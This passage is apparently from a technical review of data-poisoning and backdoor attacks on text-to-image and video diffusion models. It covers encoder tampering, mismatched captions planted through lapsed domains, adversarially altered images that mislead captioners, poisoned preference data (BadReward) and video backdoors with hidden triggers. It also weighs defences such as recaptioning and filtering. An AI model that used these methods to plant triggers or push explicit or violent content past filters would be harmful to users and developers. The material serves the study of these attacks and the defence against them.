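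Chen and Zhu's explanation starts from the two loss terms. The backdoor term draws prompts with the trigger towards the target, while the utility term limits changes to ordinary prompts. They argue that the target itself therefore usually moves little, and that the prompts around it shift to accommodate the ones drawn in. Write Δ(x) for the change in the text vector of prompt x. For a prompt at a small distance δ from the target x₀,

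Δ(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δ(x₀) + J·δ

where J is the matrix of derivatives of Δ at x₀. Since the target moves little, Δ(x₀) is small. But if J is large, prompts that differ only slightly from the target can move a long way. Chen and Zhu tested this by comparing each prompt with close variants. The drift changed more sharply between variants for black-and-white prompts than for neutral ones, and it was concentrated in fewer directions.

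The pictures confirm the damage for style. Similarity between pictures and prompts, measured with a clean CLIP model, fell significantly more for black-and-white prompts than for neutral ones (t = −3.61, p < 0.001). For the dog backdoor there was no significant difference (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu argue that a minority of dog prompts still lost a lot of similarity, but their figures hardly support this. The fifth percentile of the change in similarity was −0.0261 for dog prompts and −0.0229 for neutral ones, and at the first percentile similarity fell slightly more for neutral prompts.

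This damage spreads differently from the damage caused by planted data. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog", related words such as "puppy" also suffered. Here the damage falls on prompts related to the attacker's target, so a user who wants a black-and-white picture may be the first to notice. When Chen and Zhu repeated Nightshade with mislabelled dogs and cats and a trainable encoder, prompts for the attacked animal moved furthest, but prompts for its substitute also moved and matched their pictures less well.

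Usual quality checks can miss this damage because they average over thousands of varied captions, very few of which concern the target. Chen and colleagues checked their altered Stable Diffusion 3 this way, using 10,000 captions for the Fréchet Inception Distance and 50 for the CLIP score. Their attack uses the same two loss terms, so it may well have caused similar damage that went undetected. However, the clean encoders might have limited any damage from their other attacks, since only the whole-scene attack altered all three encoders.

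The damage depends on how much of the encoder an attacker changes. When Chen and Zhu tested a backdoor that trains one new word vector and leaves the encoder's other weights unchanged, the similarity scores of related and neutral prompts almost completely overlapped.

### A single language model as the encoder

Developers have not settled on a standard number of text encoders. HiDream-I1, an image generator from 2025, has four, including a Llama language model. FLUX.2 uses a single encoder with 24 billion parameters.

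The Stable Diffusion 3 result about combinations does not apply to FLUX.2, which has a single text encoder and so no second, clean one to preserve the user's original scene. In this respect FLUX.2 is closer to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Corrupting its one encoder should be enough to replace a whole scene, although none of the attacks described here was used to test this on FLUX.2.

The encoder's size probably offers little protection. If adapters again needed 0.2 per cent of the encoder's 24 billion parameters, they would have about 48 million, roughly four times as many as in the largest attack on Stable Diffusion 3. Running the encoder during training would be expensive, but many organisations could afford it.

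FLUX.2 poses another difficulty for attackers because it uses outputs from several intermediate layers of its language model. Changing only a late layer would leave the earlier outputs clean, so the denoiser would receive contradictory descriptions, much as in Stable Diffusion 3 when only some of the encoders are corrupted. An attacker would have to alter a layer early enough to affect all the relevant outputs, or train those outputs together.

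### A large frozen encoder and planted data

For an attacker who only plants data, the encoder matters because it determines which prompts look alike to the denoiser. A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that a layer of the denoiser multiplies a text vector c by a matrix W. One training step on a poisoned caption with text vector a changes W by −η·g·aᵀ, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For another prompt with vector b, the output then changes by

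−η·g·(a·b)

If the vectors have length 1, a·b is their cosine similarity. With a similarity of 0.9 between "dog" and "puppy", the output for "puppy" changes 90 per cent as much as the output for "dog", compared with 30 per cent at a similarity of 0.3. An encoder that separates the two words more clearly should therefore reduce the spread to related prompts. This is an inference, since a real denoiser has many layers and reads a sequence of vectors.

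A text encoder that separates similar prompts more clearly could also help an attacker who wants a hidden trigger. If a caption has nearly the same vectors with and without the trigger, the poison affects both versions, and clean examples of the ordinary caption counteract it. A clearer difference lets the denoiser learn the bad behaviour only for the version with the trigger. If the vectors are identical, no training data can make the denoiser treat the two prompts differently. For example, the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion converts text to lower case, so it gives "Dog" and "dog" the same vectors, whereas a case-sensitive encoder can tell them apart.

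Adding encoders should therefore have opposite effects on the two kinds of attack. If an attacker tampers with one encoder, a clean one still encodes the original scene and can weaken the attack. If the attacker plants training data instead, all the encoders are clean and the denoiser can learn from any of them. When T5 produces distinct outputs for two prompts that CLIP encodes almost identically, the denoiser can learn the poisoned association from the difference in T5's output.

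The narrower spread might also make a single concept easier to poison, because the effect of clean examples would spread less between related words too. Correct pictures of puppies help to protect "dog" only if the encoder gives the two words similar vectors. When Shan and colleagues counted the clean examples related to each concept, they included every word whose CLIP vector was within 4.8 of the concept's, a threshold based on typical distances between synonyms. An encoder that separates words more clearly would put fewer of those examples near the target, so the attacker would have less clean data to outweigh but would affect fewer other prompts.

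A large language model may also place some prompts closer together than CLIP does. In CLIP, the name of the fantasy artist Michael Whelan lies far from "fantasy art". A language model trained on enough text may encode what Whelan paints in the vector for his name. Poison aimed at the genre could then affect prompts that name him without the denoiser having to learn the connection from pictures. The denoiser in Stable Diffusion XL apparently did learn it that way.

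The closest existing test suggests that a large frozen encoder does not prevent poisoning. DeepFloyd, one of the four generators in the Nightshade experiments, uses a frozen T5 encoder instead of CLIP. In the transfer tests between those generators, success rates never fell below 72 per cent. However, Shan and colleagues measured in detail how far the poisoning spread to related prompts only on Stable Diffusion XL, which uses CLIP, so it is unknown whether T5 reduces that spread.

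Dai and colleagues' experiments leave a similar gap. FLUX.1, which encodes prompts with both CLIP and T5, still learned their composite targets reliably, but they used only Stable Diffusion 1.4 to test whether words close to the trigger also activate the backdoor. Running that test on FLUX.1 would give a first indication of whether T5 makes a trigger more precise, although the generators' different denoisers could also affect the result.

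## Recaptioned and filtered training data

A frozen encoder passes on whatever caption it receives, so a false caption can harm the generator only if it is still paired with its picture during training. Many developers now replace some or most web captions with machine-written ones and delete some pictures.

Recaptioning and filtering change the data, so they would protect a U-Net as well as a transformer. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, for example, applied recaptioning to Stable Diffusion, and the share of images that people judged successful rose from 29.25 to 48.06 per cent.

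### How developers replace captions

Betker, Goh and colleagues describe the captions used to train DALL-E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image generator, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*. They built a captioner, a language model that writes a description from a CLIP embedding of the image. At first it left out details, as web captions do. They then trained it further on long descriptions that covered the surroundings, style, colours and any visible text, and ran it on every image in the dataset.

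Each time an image came up in training, the code picked either its original caption or the new one, with a fixed probability. Betker and colleagues kept some originals because machine-written captions follow patterns, such as always starting with "a", and a generator trained only on them may handle other prompts badly. They tried using new captions 65, 80, 90 and 95 per cent of the time. The 65 per cent version fell so far behind that they stopped training it early, and higher proportions always scored better. DALL-E 3 used 95 per cent.

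Other developers replaced fewer captions. For Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues used an even mix of original and machine-written captions, which raised a test model's score on GenEval, a benchmark for following prompts, from 43.27 to 49.78 per cent. *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) also describes a training set in which the original caption and a long machine-written one were equally likely to be used.

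*On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the documentation of 13 generators. Every model since DALL-E 3 with a disclosed captioning method used machine-written captions. OpenAI and Google used their own captioners, while the other developers used public ones. The survey found no concrete information about captions for FLUX or Stable Diffusion XL, so outsiders can't calculate how much recaptioning protects these two models.

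### A false caption after recaptioning

Getting a mismatched image-caption pair into a web dataset can be cheap. Collections such as LAION-400M list captions with the web addresses of images, and developers download the images later. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain can put a different picture at an address the dataset already lists. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) identified suitable captions whose image domains were for sale for a total of 1,000 dollars. They swapped the pictures only in their own copy of the data.

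Poisoning 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, made a CLIP model misclassify a chosen picture in 60 per cent of cases. CLIP is not an image generator, so this is better evidence about attackers' access to training data than about what a generator would learn from it.

Suppose such an attacker pairs a nude photograph with the caption "a photo of a dog". The captioner receives only the picture, so if it is accurate, it replaces the caption with something like "a naked person lying on a bed", which matches the picture. The generator can still learn from this pair to draw nudity on request, but the new caption doesn't train it to produce nudity when asked for a dog.

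The protection depends on how many captions the developer replaces. Let p be the poisoned share before recaptioning, as in the calculation for rectified flow, and r the fraction of captions replaced. With an accurate captioner, the share falls to

p′ = (1 − r)·p / (1 − r·p)

In the earlier example of 900 correct and 100 mismatched pairs, if the developer replaces half the captions, 50 nudes still have the dog caption on average. All 900 correct pictures still have captions that mention a dog, so the poisoned share falls from 10 per cent to 50 out of 950, or about 5.3 per cent. If the developer replaces 95 per cent of the captions, the share is 5 out of 905, or about 0.55 per cent. To get back to 10 per cent, the attacker would need 200 mismatched pictures in the first case and 2,000 in the second.

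Classifier-free guidance should reduce the proportion further. In the approximation used earlier, a picture gets less weight if it often appears under other captions, and recaptioning makes this happen. At a guidance value of 2, the expected proportion of nudes drops to about 2.7 per cent with half the captions replaced and to about 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent replaced.

These figures are for all captions about dogs combined. If a model learned separately from short web captions and long machine-written ones, the short group would still be 10 per cent poisoned, since recaptioning removes correct and false captions from it at the same rate. Models generalise between similar captions, so the true figure for a short prompt is probably between 10 per cent and the combined figure. To improve the pictures, Betker and colleagues recommend that a language model expand each short prompt into a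 long description before the generator draws it. This also makes prompts more like the captions that recaptioning has cleaned.

A backdoor with a trigger is harder to dilute. If no clean caption contains the trigger, every caption that does is poisoned, and recaptioning only makes those captions rarer. The code picks a caption afresh each time it uses a picture, so a picture with a 5 per cent chance of getting its original caption still has a 64 per cent chance of appearing with it at least once in 20 passes through the data. It is an open question whether so few appearances are enough to teach a large generator the backdoor. The safest policy for developers is to drop original captions that clearly don't match their pictures.

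### Filters for sexual and violent pictures

Before the main training of Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues used classifiers to remove sexually explicit pictures from the dataset. They also removed pictures with low scores from an automatic rating of visual appeal, and groups of near-duplicates. Removing near-duplicates was meant to stop the generator from copying training images, but it could also weaken an attack that relies on many variants of one picture, as the meme attacks on Stable Diffusion 2 did.

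A content filter and recaptioning together protect against explicit poison. If a filter caught 95 of the 100 nudes in the example and the developer replaced half the captions, an average of 2.5 nudes would still have the dog caption, against 900 dogs, for a poisoned share of about 0.3 per cent. The filter doesn't remove harmless targets such as cats or cows, which is partly why results with those targets may overstate the risk of explicit output from planted data.

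Violence needs a separate classifier, and Esser and colleagues do not list it among what they filtered. The choice of classifier matters, as Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) show in *The Alignment Illusion* using 256 generated pictures of accidents. Of the 159 pictures that contained blood, Stable Diffusion's safety checker rejected only eight. Q16, a classifier for a wider range of disturbing images, rejected 149, but it also rejected 43 of the 97 pictures without blood. These were generated outputs, but a developer who filters training pictures faces the same trade-off between missing gore and discarding harmless pictures.

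Wu and colleagues taught Stable Diffusion 2 to draw nudes even though its original training data had been filtered. Filtering removes examples from one training set but adds no check to the model, and the loss in the later fine-tuning rewarded the model for reproducing explicit pictures. The model had presumably also learned much about bodies, skin and poses from ordinary photographs, so it didn't have to learn nudity from scratch.

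An attacker who runs the fine-tuning has no reason to filter or recaption the data. A company that fine-tunes on collected data can do both, but it has to process its own dataset rather than rely on what the original developer did.

### Matched pairs and details that captions omit

Recaptioning changes little when an image's caption already matches it. For example, a captioner still describes the optimised Nightshade samples correctly, because their alterations target the generator's image encoder.

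Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues expect poisoned samples made for one generator to have little effect on others. The Nightshade tests found more transfer than that, but they covered only U-Net models from the same period. Stable Diffusion 3's new autoencoder stores 16 numbers in each cell of the latent grid, up from four in the older one. Old samples may therefore work less well on Stable Diffusion 3, though an attacker could make new ones.

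A caption can also be accurate but incomplete. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that never mentioned the toy. It then appeared in all the sample pictures they show, even for a prompt about a campfire. Because the captions described everything else, the model learned to add the toy regardless of the prompt.

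Jang and colleagues used this effect to spread logos. A program finds a natural place in each picture, such as the side of a backpack, and paints the logo there in the style of the original. The captions stay the same and there is no trigger. In their scenario, the attacker uploads the altered pictures to a data-sharing site, and a user fine-tunes a generator on them. They tested eight invented and six real logos, on large general datasets and on small ones for learning an art style, and report high success rates without a loss of image quality. They warn that the same method could spread hate symbols.

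The attack is much easier to carry out on fine-tuning than on original training. Under the earlier calculation, a perfect model would draw an unmentioned detail as often as it appeared in the training pictures. To put a symbol into 10 per cent of outputs, the attacker would have to put it into about 10 per cent of the training pictures. That is 40 million pictures in a dataset the size of LAION-400M, but only 100 in a shared fine-tuning set of 1,000. Real models can draw the detail more often than this, as they did with the squares in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

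Recaptioning protects against such an attack only if the captioner mentions the symbol. The generator can then learn to draw the symbol when a prompt asks for it. Long descriptions should help, especially if they cover backgrounds and visible text, but an attacker will try to make the symbol small and inconspicuous.

Captioners trained to avoid explicit language could cause a similar problem with sexual content. If a captioner describes a nude as "a person lying on a bed", the generator gets an explicit picture with a harmless caption, even if the original caption was accurate. None of the studies described here measured how often captioners do this. It would make a content filter more important, because the captions wouldn't reliably separate nudity from ordinary prompts.

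### Captioners that write false captions

Recaptioning also lets attackers corrupt captions without writing them, by targeting the captioner. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues altered photographs in ways people would not notice, so that a captioner's image encoder gave them nearly the same features as a different picture. The captioner might then describe a statue as a cat. If the developer trains on this caption, the generator learns to draw statues when users ask for cats.

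Replacing more captions strengthens this attack but weakens attacks that use ordinary false captions. The table applies the earlier arithmetic to 900 correct pairs and 100 poisoned pictures. In the last column, the poisoned pictures have true web captions, but the captioner always writes false ones.

| Captions replaced | Poisoned share with false web captions and an accurate captioner | Poisoned share with true web captions and a misled captioner |
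|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 0.55% | 9.5% |
| all | 0% | 10% |

Altered pictures do not always mislead the captioner. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues tested the public captioners LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, the last of which was used for Stable Diffusion 3. The captioners gave the intended false description to between 71 and 73 per cent of the altered pictures from LAION-Aesthetic, and to 89 to 93 per cent of those from a collection of more detailed photographs. Asking for shorter or longer captions made little difference.

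They then fine-tuned three generators on 12,500 pairs each, with 125 poisoned pairs for each of 25 concepts. For comparison, they repeated the training with mismatched pairs whose pictures were unaltered. They judged success with the same kind of CLIP test as in the Nightshade experiments.

| Generator | Denoiser | Success with misled captioner | Success with plain mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
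| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | U-Net | 95% | 85% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | U-Net | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX.1 | transformer | 99% | 100% |

This is some of the most direct evidence that poisoned data alone affects transformers as well as U-Nets. FLUX.1 failed on nearly every poisoned concept, although it processed only a quarter as many training examples as Stable Diffusion 2.1. Each concept's poison made up 1 per cent of the fine-tuning set, about the same proportion as in earlier work by Shan and colleagues, who successfully poisoned model updates with 1,000 mismatched pairs.

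The result has limits. Poison for all 25 targeted concepts made up a quarter of the data. If the clean pairs were spread evenly over a hundred concepts, poison would make up more than half of the examples for each targeted concept. The experimenters tested each concept with only ten generated pictures. A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 fails this test 9 per cent of the time, and there is no corresponding figure for a clean FLUX.1. The success rates also assume that every poisoned picture fooled the captioner, so a real attacker would have to plant more pictures than the experiment used.

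Poisoning Stable Diffusion 2.1 with fewer pictures still succeeded 58 per cent of the time with 25 poisoned pictures per concept and 82 per cent with 50. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, the success rate was 97 per cent with 500 poisoned pictures per concept.

The altered pictures were somewhat more effective than plain mismatched pairs in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the alterations raise the training loss and so change the model more. FLUX.1 showed no such advantage, but its success rates of 99 and 100 per cent were too high to reveal one.

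The study tested only harmless targets. With an explicit target, the poisoned picture would still look explicit, and a content filter might remove it before the captioner's mistake could affect training. The attacker would have to mislead both the captioner and the filter with the same alterations, which the study did not attempt.

Several defences worked against the basic attack in tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Compressing each picture before captioning removed the effect completely. Using CLIP to check whether each caption fits its picture caught all the poisoned pairs but also discarded 5 per cent of the clean ones. When the attacker prepared for these defences, the captioner mislabelled 89 per cent of the compressed pictures, and the CLIP check caught only 6 per cent of the poisoned pairs.

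A stronger method cleans each picture with a separate diffusion model. It reduced mislabelling to 1.7 per cent even against the prepared attacker, but it also blurred the content enough to make the captions worse. A developer applying a common quality standard would have had to discard more than a quarter of the dataset. Cleaning 50,000 pictures took over 26 days on one graphics processor.

Another option is to use several captioners, as Nvidia does for its SANA generator, and choose among their captions using CLIP. Against the prepared attack, a fairly random choice reduced mislabelling to 38 per cent and the attack's success on the generator to 60 per cent. Always taking the caption with the best CLIP score made mislabelling worse, at 99 per cent, because the attacker had prepared the pictures to score well on CLIP.

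Keeping the captioner private helps, but not reliably. Without access to its weights, the attackers misled CogVLM with only 19 per cent of their pictures, but they misled Microsoft's commercial captioning service with 42 per cent and Google's with 45 per cent. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on pictures that had misled these services, the attack succeeded in 82 per cent of cases for Microsoft's and 73 per cent for Google's. The attackers reported the problem to Microsoft, which replied that the problem had no security impact.

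### Poisoned preference data

Many developers add a final stage in which the generator learns from human preferences. People choose the better of two pictures made for the same prompt. Recaptioning offers no protection here, because the text in each record is that shared prompt, and replacing it with a description of one picture would make the comparison meaningless.

Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 generators and found that every one with a public technical report since August 2025 used such a stage. They date the trend to 2025, but Stable Diffusion 3, which their survey leaves out, was already trained on preferences in 2024.

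There are two common methods. In the first, the developer trains a reward model, a network that scores pictures, by minimising

L = −E log σ(r(c, x_w) − r(c, x_l))

where c is the prompt, x_w the preferred picture, x_l the rejected one, r the score and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The generator then makes a group of pictures for each prompt and learns to favour the high-scoring ones. The second method, direct preference optimisation, trains the generator on the human choices without a separate reward model.

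The BadReward attack works without control over annotators' choices. The attacker submits two pictures for a harmless prompt, a good one with faint alterations and a visibly worse one, and annotators honestly choose the good one. But the alterations make its features resemble those of a picture containing, for example, blood, and training attributes the choice to those features. In a small test, annotators preferred the altered picture in 91.67 per cent of 120 pairs and flagged only one as suspicious.

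The attacker must know which image encoder the developer uses and be able to submit pictures for annotation. Duan and colleagues assume this knowledge and access but do not show that anyone has them.

Poison made up 2 per cent of the preference data. Of the six targets, one was blood in response to prompts about accidents, and the others were mostly harmless or stereotyped details, such as bald heads on company executives. For comparison, Duan and colleagues also ran two fine-tuning attacks, Nightshade and B², which plants pictures to create a bias. They counted a target as present if a majority of three vision-language models detected it.

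| Attack | Blood, Stable Diffusion XL | Blood, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Average of six targets, XL | Average of six targets, 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.1% | 4.7% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| Nightshade, during fine-tuning | 43.8% | 84.4% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| B², during fine-tuning | 53.1% | 85.9% | 73.7% | 80.9% |
| BadReward, direct preference optimisation | 51.6% | 40.6% | 75.3% | 70.8% |
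| BadReward, reward model | 60.9% | 92.6% | 66.5% | 67.4% |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 has a transformer denoiser and a rectified-flow objective, while Stable Diffusion XL has neither. On average, the two fine-tuning attacks worked slightly better on the newer model, which is further evidence that these changes provide no general protection. The results for blood come closest to testing violent content on a newer generator, but blood in an accident scene is much less surprising than gore in response to a prompt about a dog.

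Duan and colleagues point out that BadReward beat the stronger fine-tuning attack in seven of 12 comparisons, counting the better of BadReward's two methods each time. The averages show no consistent advantage for poisoning preference data.

A clean reward model tends to give bloodier pictures lower scores. Of the two that Duan and colleagues trained, one scored the bloodier picture higher in 25.8 per cent of pairs and the other in 7.8 per cent. After poisoning, these figures rose to 97.6 and 89.8 per cent.

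Even a small bias in the reward can have a large effect because of how the training uses the scores. For each picture in a group, the training code computes

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

and makes pictures with a positive A_i more likely. Suppose that three pictures score 0.50 and the one with blood scores 0.52. Its A_i is about 1.7, exactly what it would be if it had scored 0.70. Other differences in quality between the pictures can hide such a small gap in any one group, but over many groups they tend to cancel out while the bias remains.

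Preference training can also help the defender. When Duan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 during fine-tuning and then trained it on clean preferences, the effect of the poison gradually faded. The clean training used many prompts about the poisoned word, so a developer who doesn't know which word was poisoned may see less benefit.

Poisoned preferences are hard to detect. None of the six statistical detectors in the study caught more than 23.8 per cent of the poisoned pairs when set to flag 5 per cent of the clean ones. Poisoning also barely changed either generator's quality scores for ordinary prompts.

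In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the attack mostly failed on one target, cats in a flat anime style. It succeeded in 1.95 per cent of cases with a reward model and 15.62 per cent with direct preference optimisation, while B² reached 63.28 per cent during fine-tuning. Before the attack, the model had drawn no such cats in 256 attempts. Duan and colleagues suggest that the reward model had nothing to reinforce, because it can only score pictures that the generator already makes. If so, filtering sexual images out of the original data should protect better against this attack than against poisoned fine-tuning, because a corrupted reward model cannot reinforce nudes that the generator never draws for harmless prompts.

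## Video generators

The attacks described so far target single images. A video generator denoises all the frames of a clip together, so poisoned data can also teach it how a scene should change over time. The main evidence is *BadVideo* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which planted backdoors in text-to-video models with convolutional denoisers and in others with transformer denoisers. The attacker in that study runs the fine-tuning, and none of the target outputs is sexual or gory. Two studies from 2026 attack models that predict what a moving camera will see next, and one of them comes close to testing an attacker who can only plant data.

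### What changes when the output is a clip

For video, the training example x_0 is a block of frames, and training minimises a squared error over the whole block. The rectified-flow calculation for a poisoned caption therefore also applies to video clips.

A small detail contributes little to that error. If an offensive sign fills a tenth of the frame in eight of a clip's 16 frames, it accounts for about 5 per cent of the numbers in the block, so the network can greatly reduce its loss without learning the sign. A change of mood across the whole picture accounts for much more. Shan and colleagues found art styles easier to poison than objects, perhaps for a similar reason.

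Video prompts also leave more unspecified than image prompts do. Wang, Zhu and colleagues divide these unrequested details into static ones, such as background objects, and dynamic ones, such as movements and transitions. If a user asks for a woman talking to the camera, the prompt doesn't specify what hangs on the wall behind her or whether it changes. An attacker can put harmful content there without contradicting the prompt. Avoiding such contradictions also seemed to help the image backdoors in Lin and colleagues' benchmark. Moderation that checks frames one at a time can also miss harmful content spread over several frames.

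Many video generators learn from still images too. Some developers start with a trained image model and add layers that handle time. Others train all the layers on a mixture of images and clips, as with LaVie, one of the models in *BadVideo*. An attacker could therefore plant stills, which are easier to make than clips. A model can't learn a transition from a still, but it could learn to associate a harmless caption with an explicit scene.

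Poisoned stills could affect a video model's clips because the network uses largely the same weights for both. Developers presumably include images because what a model learns from them also improves its clips, and poison could spread in the same way. A perfect model would use the number of frames it is denoising to learn separate outputs for single images and clips. Its clips would then be unaffected, since the training clips in this example are all clean. None of the video studies measured whether poisoned stills affect clips.

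Models often write the captions for video clips. *BadVideo* uses clips from Panda-70M, a collection of 70 million videos captioned by several models. As with images, an accurate captioner would replace a false caption and drop an artificial trigger word. With video, however, a captioner that looks at only a few frames may miss a change between them, so its caption could describe the start of a clip accurately and leave out the harmful ending.

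### The BadVideo attack

Wang, Zhu and colleagues consider a user who downloads a pretrained video model, pays a third party to fine-tune it, and checks the returned model with standard quality measures. The third party is the attacker, who adds a trigger to some of the captions, pairs them with clips that contain the target, and leaves the rest of the data clean. The attacker uses the ordinary training procedure, without a special loss, and keeps the text encoder frozen, but chooses how much of the data to poison and how long to train.

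The three targets all unfold over time:

- A swear word appears in two halves, in different frames.
- A politician in the background turns into a pig.
- The mood of the scene gradually changes to horror.

The poisoned clips still match their captions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues made them with other image and video generators, at an estimated computing cost of about $6 for 200 clips.

The experiment used two models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clips, 20 per cent of them poisoned. LaVie has 3 billion parameters and a convolutional denoiser, and generates 16-frame clips. Open-Sora 1.2 has 1.1 billion parameters, a transformer denoiser and rectified-flow sampling. The test prompts were 1,000 captions that neither model had trained on, with the trigger added. A multimodal language model judged whether each output contained the target, and volunteers watched a random sample of 100 videos.

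The supplement to *BadVideo* (2025) adds two newer transformer models, CogVideoX with 5 billion parameters and Wan2.1 with 1.3 billion. The table gives success rates as judged by human raters, with the model judge's rates in brackets.

| Generator | Denoiser | Split swear word | Mocking transformation | Horror mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | convolutional | 92.3% (84.3%) | 91.6% (86.5%) | 90.2% (88.2%) |
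| Open-Sora 1.2 | transformer | 79.5% (80.5%) | 83.3% (81.6%) | 93.5% (96.4%) |
| CogVideoX | transformer | 93.2% (88.5%) | 94.5% (86.1%) | 95.6% (87.9%) |
| Wan2.1 | transformer | 93.8% (90.1%) | 92.2% (89.7%) | 94.0% (88.9%) |

Neither judge found any of the targets in videos from the original models or from versions fine-tuned on clean clips, so false alarms cannot explain these rates. A transformer denoiser doesn't protect a model against an attacker who runs the fine-tuning. Of the results in the video studies, the horror results come closest to showing disturbing output from harmless prompts.

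Wang, Zhu and colleagues also varied the poisoned part of the dataset from 5 to 30 per cent, or from 50 to 300 clips. At 20 per cent, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time for each of the three targets, as scored by the model judge. The quality of ordinary videos remained stable across the range. At every setting, all the clips with the trigger in their captions are poisoned, so adding poison only gives the model more examples to learn from.

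Success also depended on the number of passes through the data. On LaVie, all three attacks had success rates above 70 per cent after 80 passes, and the rates rose with further training. But a company updating a model on a large collection may use each clip only a few times.

The backdoors survived further training on clean data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models for up to 100 passes on clean clips equal to 10 per cent of the original training set, and the success rate, as scored by the model judge, stayed above 80 per cent for every target. Zhai and colleagues had found similar persistence in Stable Diffusion. Clean captions don't contain the trigger, so this training includes no examples of the correct output for a triggered prompt.

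Changing the trigger made little difference to the attack's success on LaVie. With two less conspicuous types of trigger, the success rate as judged by humans ranged from 89.2 to 92.6 per cent. A single model could also hold all three backdoors, each with its own trigger, and they were only slightly less effective.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked ordinary output with the Fréchet Video Distance, which compares sets of videos as the Fréchet Inception Distance compares sets of images. Lower scores are better on both. Fine-tuning alone improved all four generators, so the fairest comparison is with a model fine-tuned on clean clips.

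| Generator | Original | Fine-tuned on clean clips | With a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | 394.07 | 327.39 | 320.36 to 352.90 |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | 342.41 | 310.77 | 312.31 to 358.12 |
| CogVideoX | 425.79 | 420.18 | 431.74 to 443.78 |
| Wan2.1 | 466.83 | 457.64 | 444.86 to 459.02 |

The largest loss was in Open-Sora, where two of the three backdoors worsened the score by more than 44 points. A user who could compare only with the original model would see the score worsen by at most 16 points in Open-Sora and improve in LaVie and Wan2.1.

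### Does the denoiser explain the differences?

LaVie and Open-Sora look like a test of a convolutional denoiser against a transformer, and people found the split swear word less often in Open-Sora's videos. Before looking for a cause, it is worth checking whether chance could produce the gap. If volunteers judged 100 videos for each model and target, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂ is approximately

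1.96 · √[p₁(1 − p₁)/100 + p₂(1 − p₂)/100]

| Target | LaVie minus Open-Sora, in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Split swear word | 12.8 | 9.5 |
| Mocking transformation | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Horror mood | −3.3 | 7.6 |

Of the three gaps, only the one for the swear word exceeds the margin. This assumes 100 videos per condition, which is uncertain. The published figures are not whole percentages, as they would be with one yes-or-no judgment on each of 100 videos, so they probably combine the answers of several volunteers. If the 100 videos were divided among all six conditions, the margins would be almost two and a half times as wide and none of the gaps would exceed them.

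The model judge's results were different. Its gaps were 3.8 points for the swear word, 4.9 for the transformation and −8.2 for the horror mood, so LaVie was easier to attack with the first two targets and harder to attack with the third. All three gaps are larger than the margin of error if the model judged 1,000 videos per condition. The swear-word gap is also less than a third of the size that people found.

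Even a reliable gap between LaVie and Open-Sora would not show that the denoiser caused it. LaVie is almost three times as large, the two models were trained on different video datasets, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues used twice the learning rate for Open-Sora. The training objectives and samplers also differ.

The denoiser is unlikely to explain Open-Sora's lower success rate, because the other two transformers, CogVideoX and Wan2.1, produced the split swear word slightly more often than LaVie did. Wan2.1 is also close to Open-Sora in size and uses flow matching too, but its human-judged success rate was 14.3 points higher. If each model was judged on 100 videos, the margin of error for that difference would be 9.2 points. The cause may be something specific to Open-Sora 1.2 or to the way it was fine-tuned. This comparison is also imperfect, because the supplement doesn't repeat the training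 settings or the number of judged videos.

Open-Sora also stood out when a model judge checked whether videos still showed the main subject and action of the prompt. Its videos passed 89.6 per cent of the time after clean fine-tuning, but only 71.0 to 74.9 per cent of the time when the model had a backdoor and the prompt contained the trigger. In the other three models, the pass rate fell by at most 5.7 percentage points. Adding the target apparently made Open-Sora more likely than the others to lose the requested scene.

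The horror mood had the highest human-judged success rate in all three transformers, as one might expect of a target that fills the frame. But it was far ahead of the other targets only in Open-Sora, and it came last in LaVie. The model judge ranked it first in LaVie and last in Wan2.1, so the evidence that whole-frame targets are easier is weak.

### A backdoor in interactive video

Interactive video generators make a clip in short chunks and let the user steer it as it is generated, for example by turning a virtual camera. Each new chunk depends on the earlier chunks, the user's actions so far and an optional prompt. The user's actions give an attacker a new place for a trigger. *BadAction* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) used a short, fixed sequence of camera movements as the trigger. Once a user makes those movements, the video freezes and no longer responds to any input.

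They attacked Astra, an interactive model built on the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1 transformer and trained with flow matching. The attacker controls both the data and the loss, which has the form

L = L_benign + λ · L_poisoned

where λ sets the weight of the poisoned examples. The training set had 100 clips, and 37.5 per cent of them froze after the trigger. This is far from planted data, because the attacker chooses every clip and can make the poisoned ones count for more than their number.

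Wu, Wang and colleagues measured success by calculating how much neighbouring frames differed after the trigger. They counted a video as frozen if it changed no more than the least-changing of 100 normal videos. By this measure the attack succeeded 91.0 per cent of the time, and ten volunteers put the rate at 89.6 per cent. The researchers also tried other triggers with the same target.

| Trigger | Success, automatic measure | Success, human judges |
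|---|---|---|
| Camera movements | 91.0% | 89.6% |
| Word in the prompt | 29.7% | 26.9% |
| Change to the starting image, five methods | 26.4% to 69.4% | 20.7% to 61.3% |
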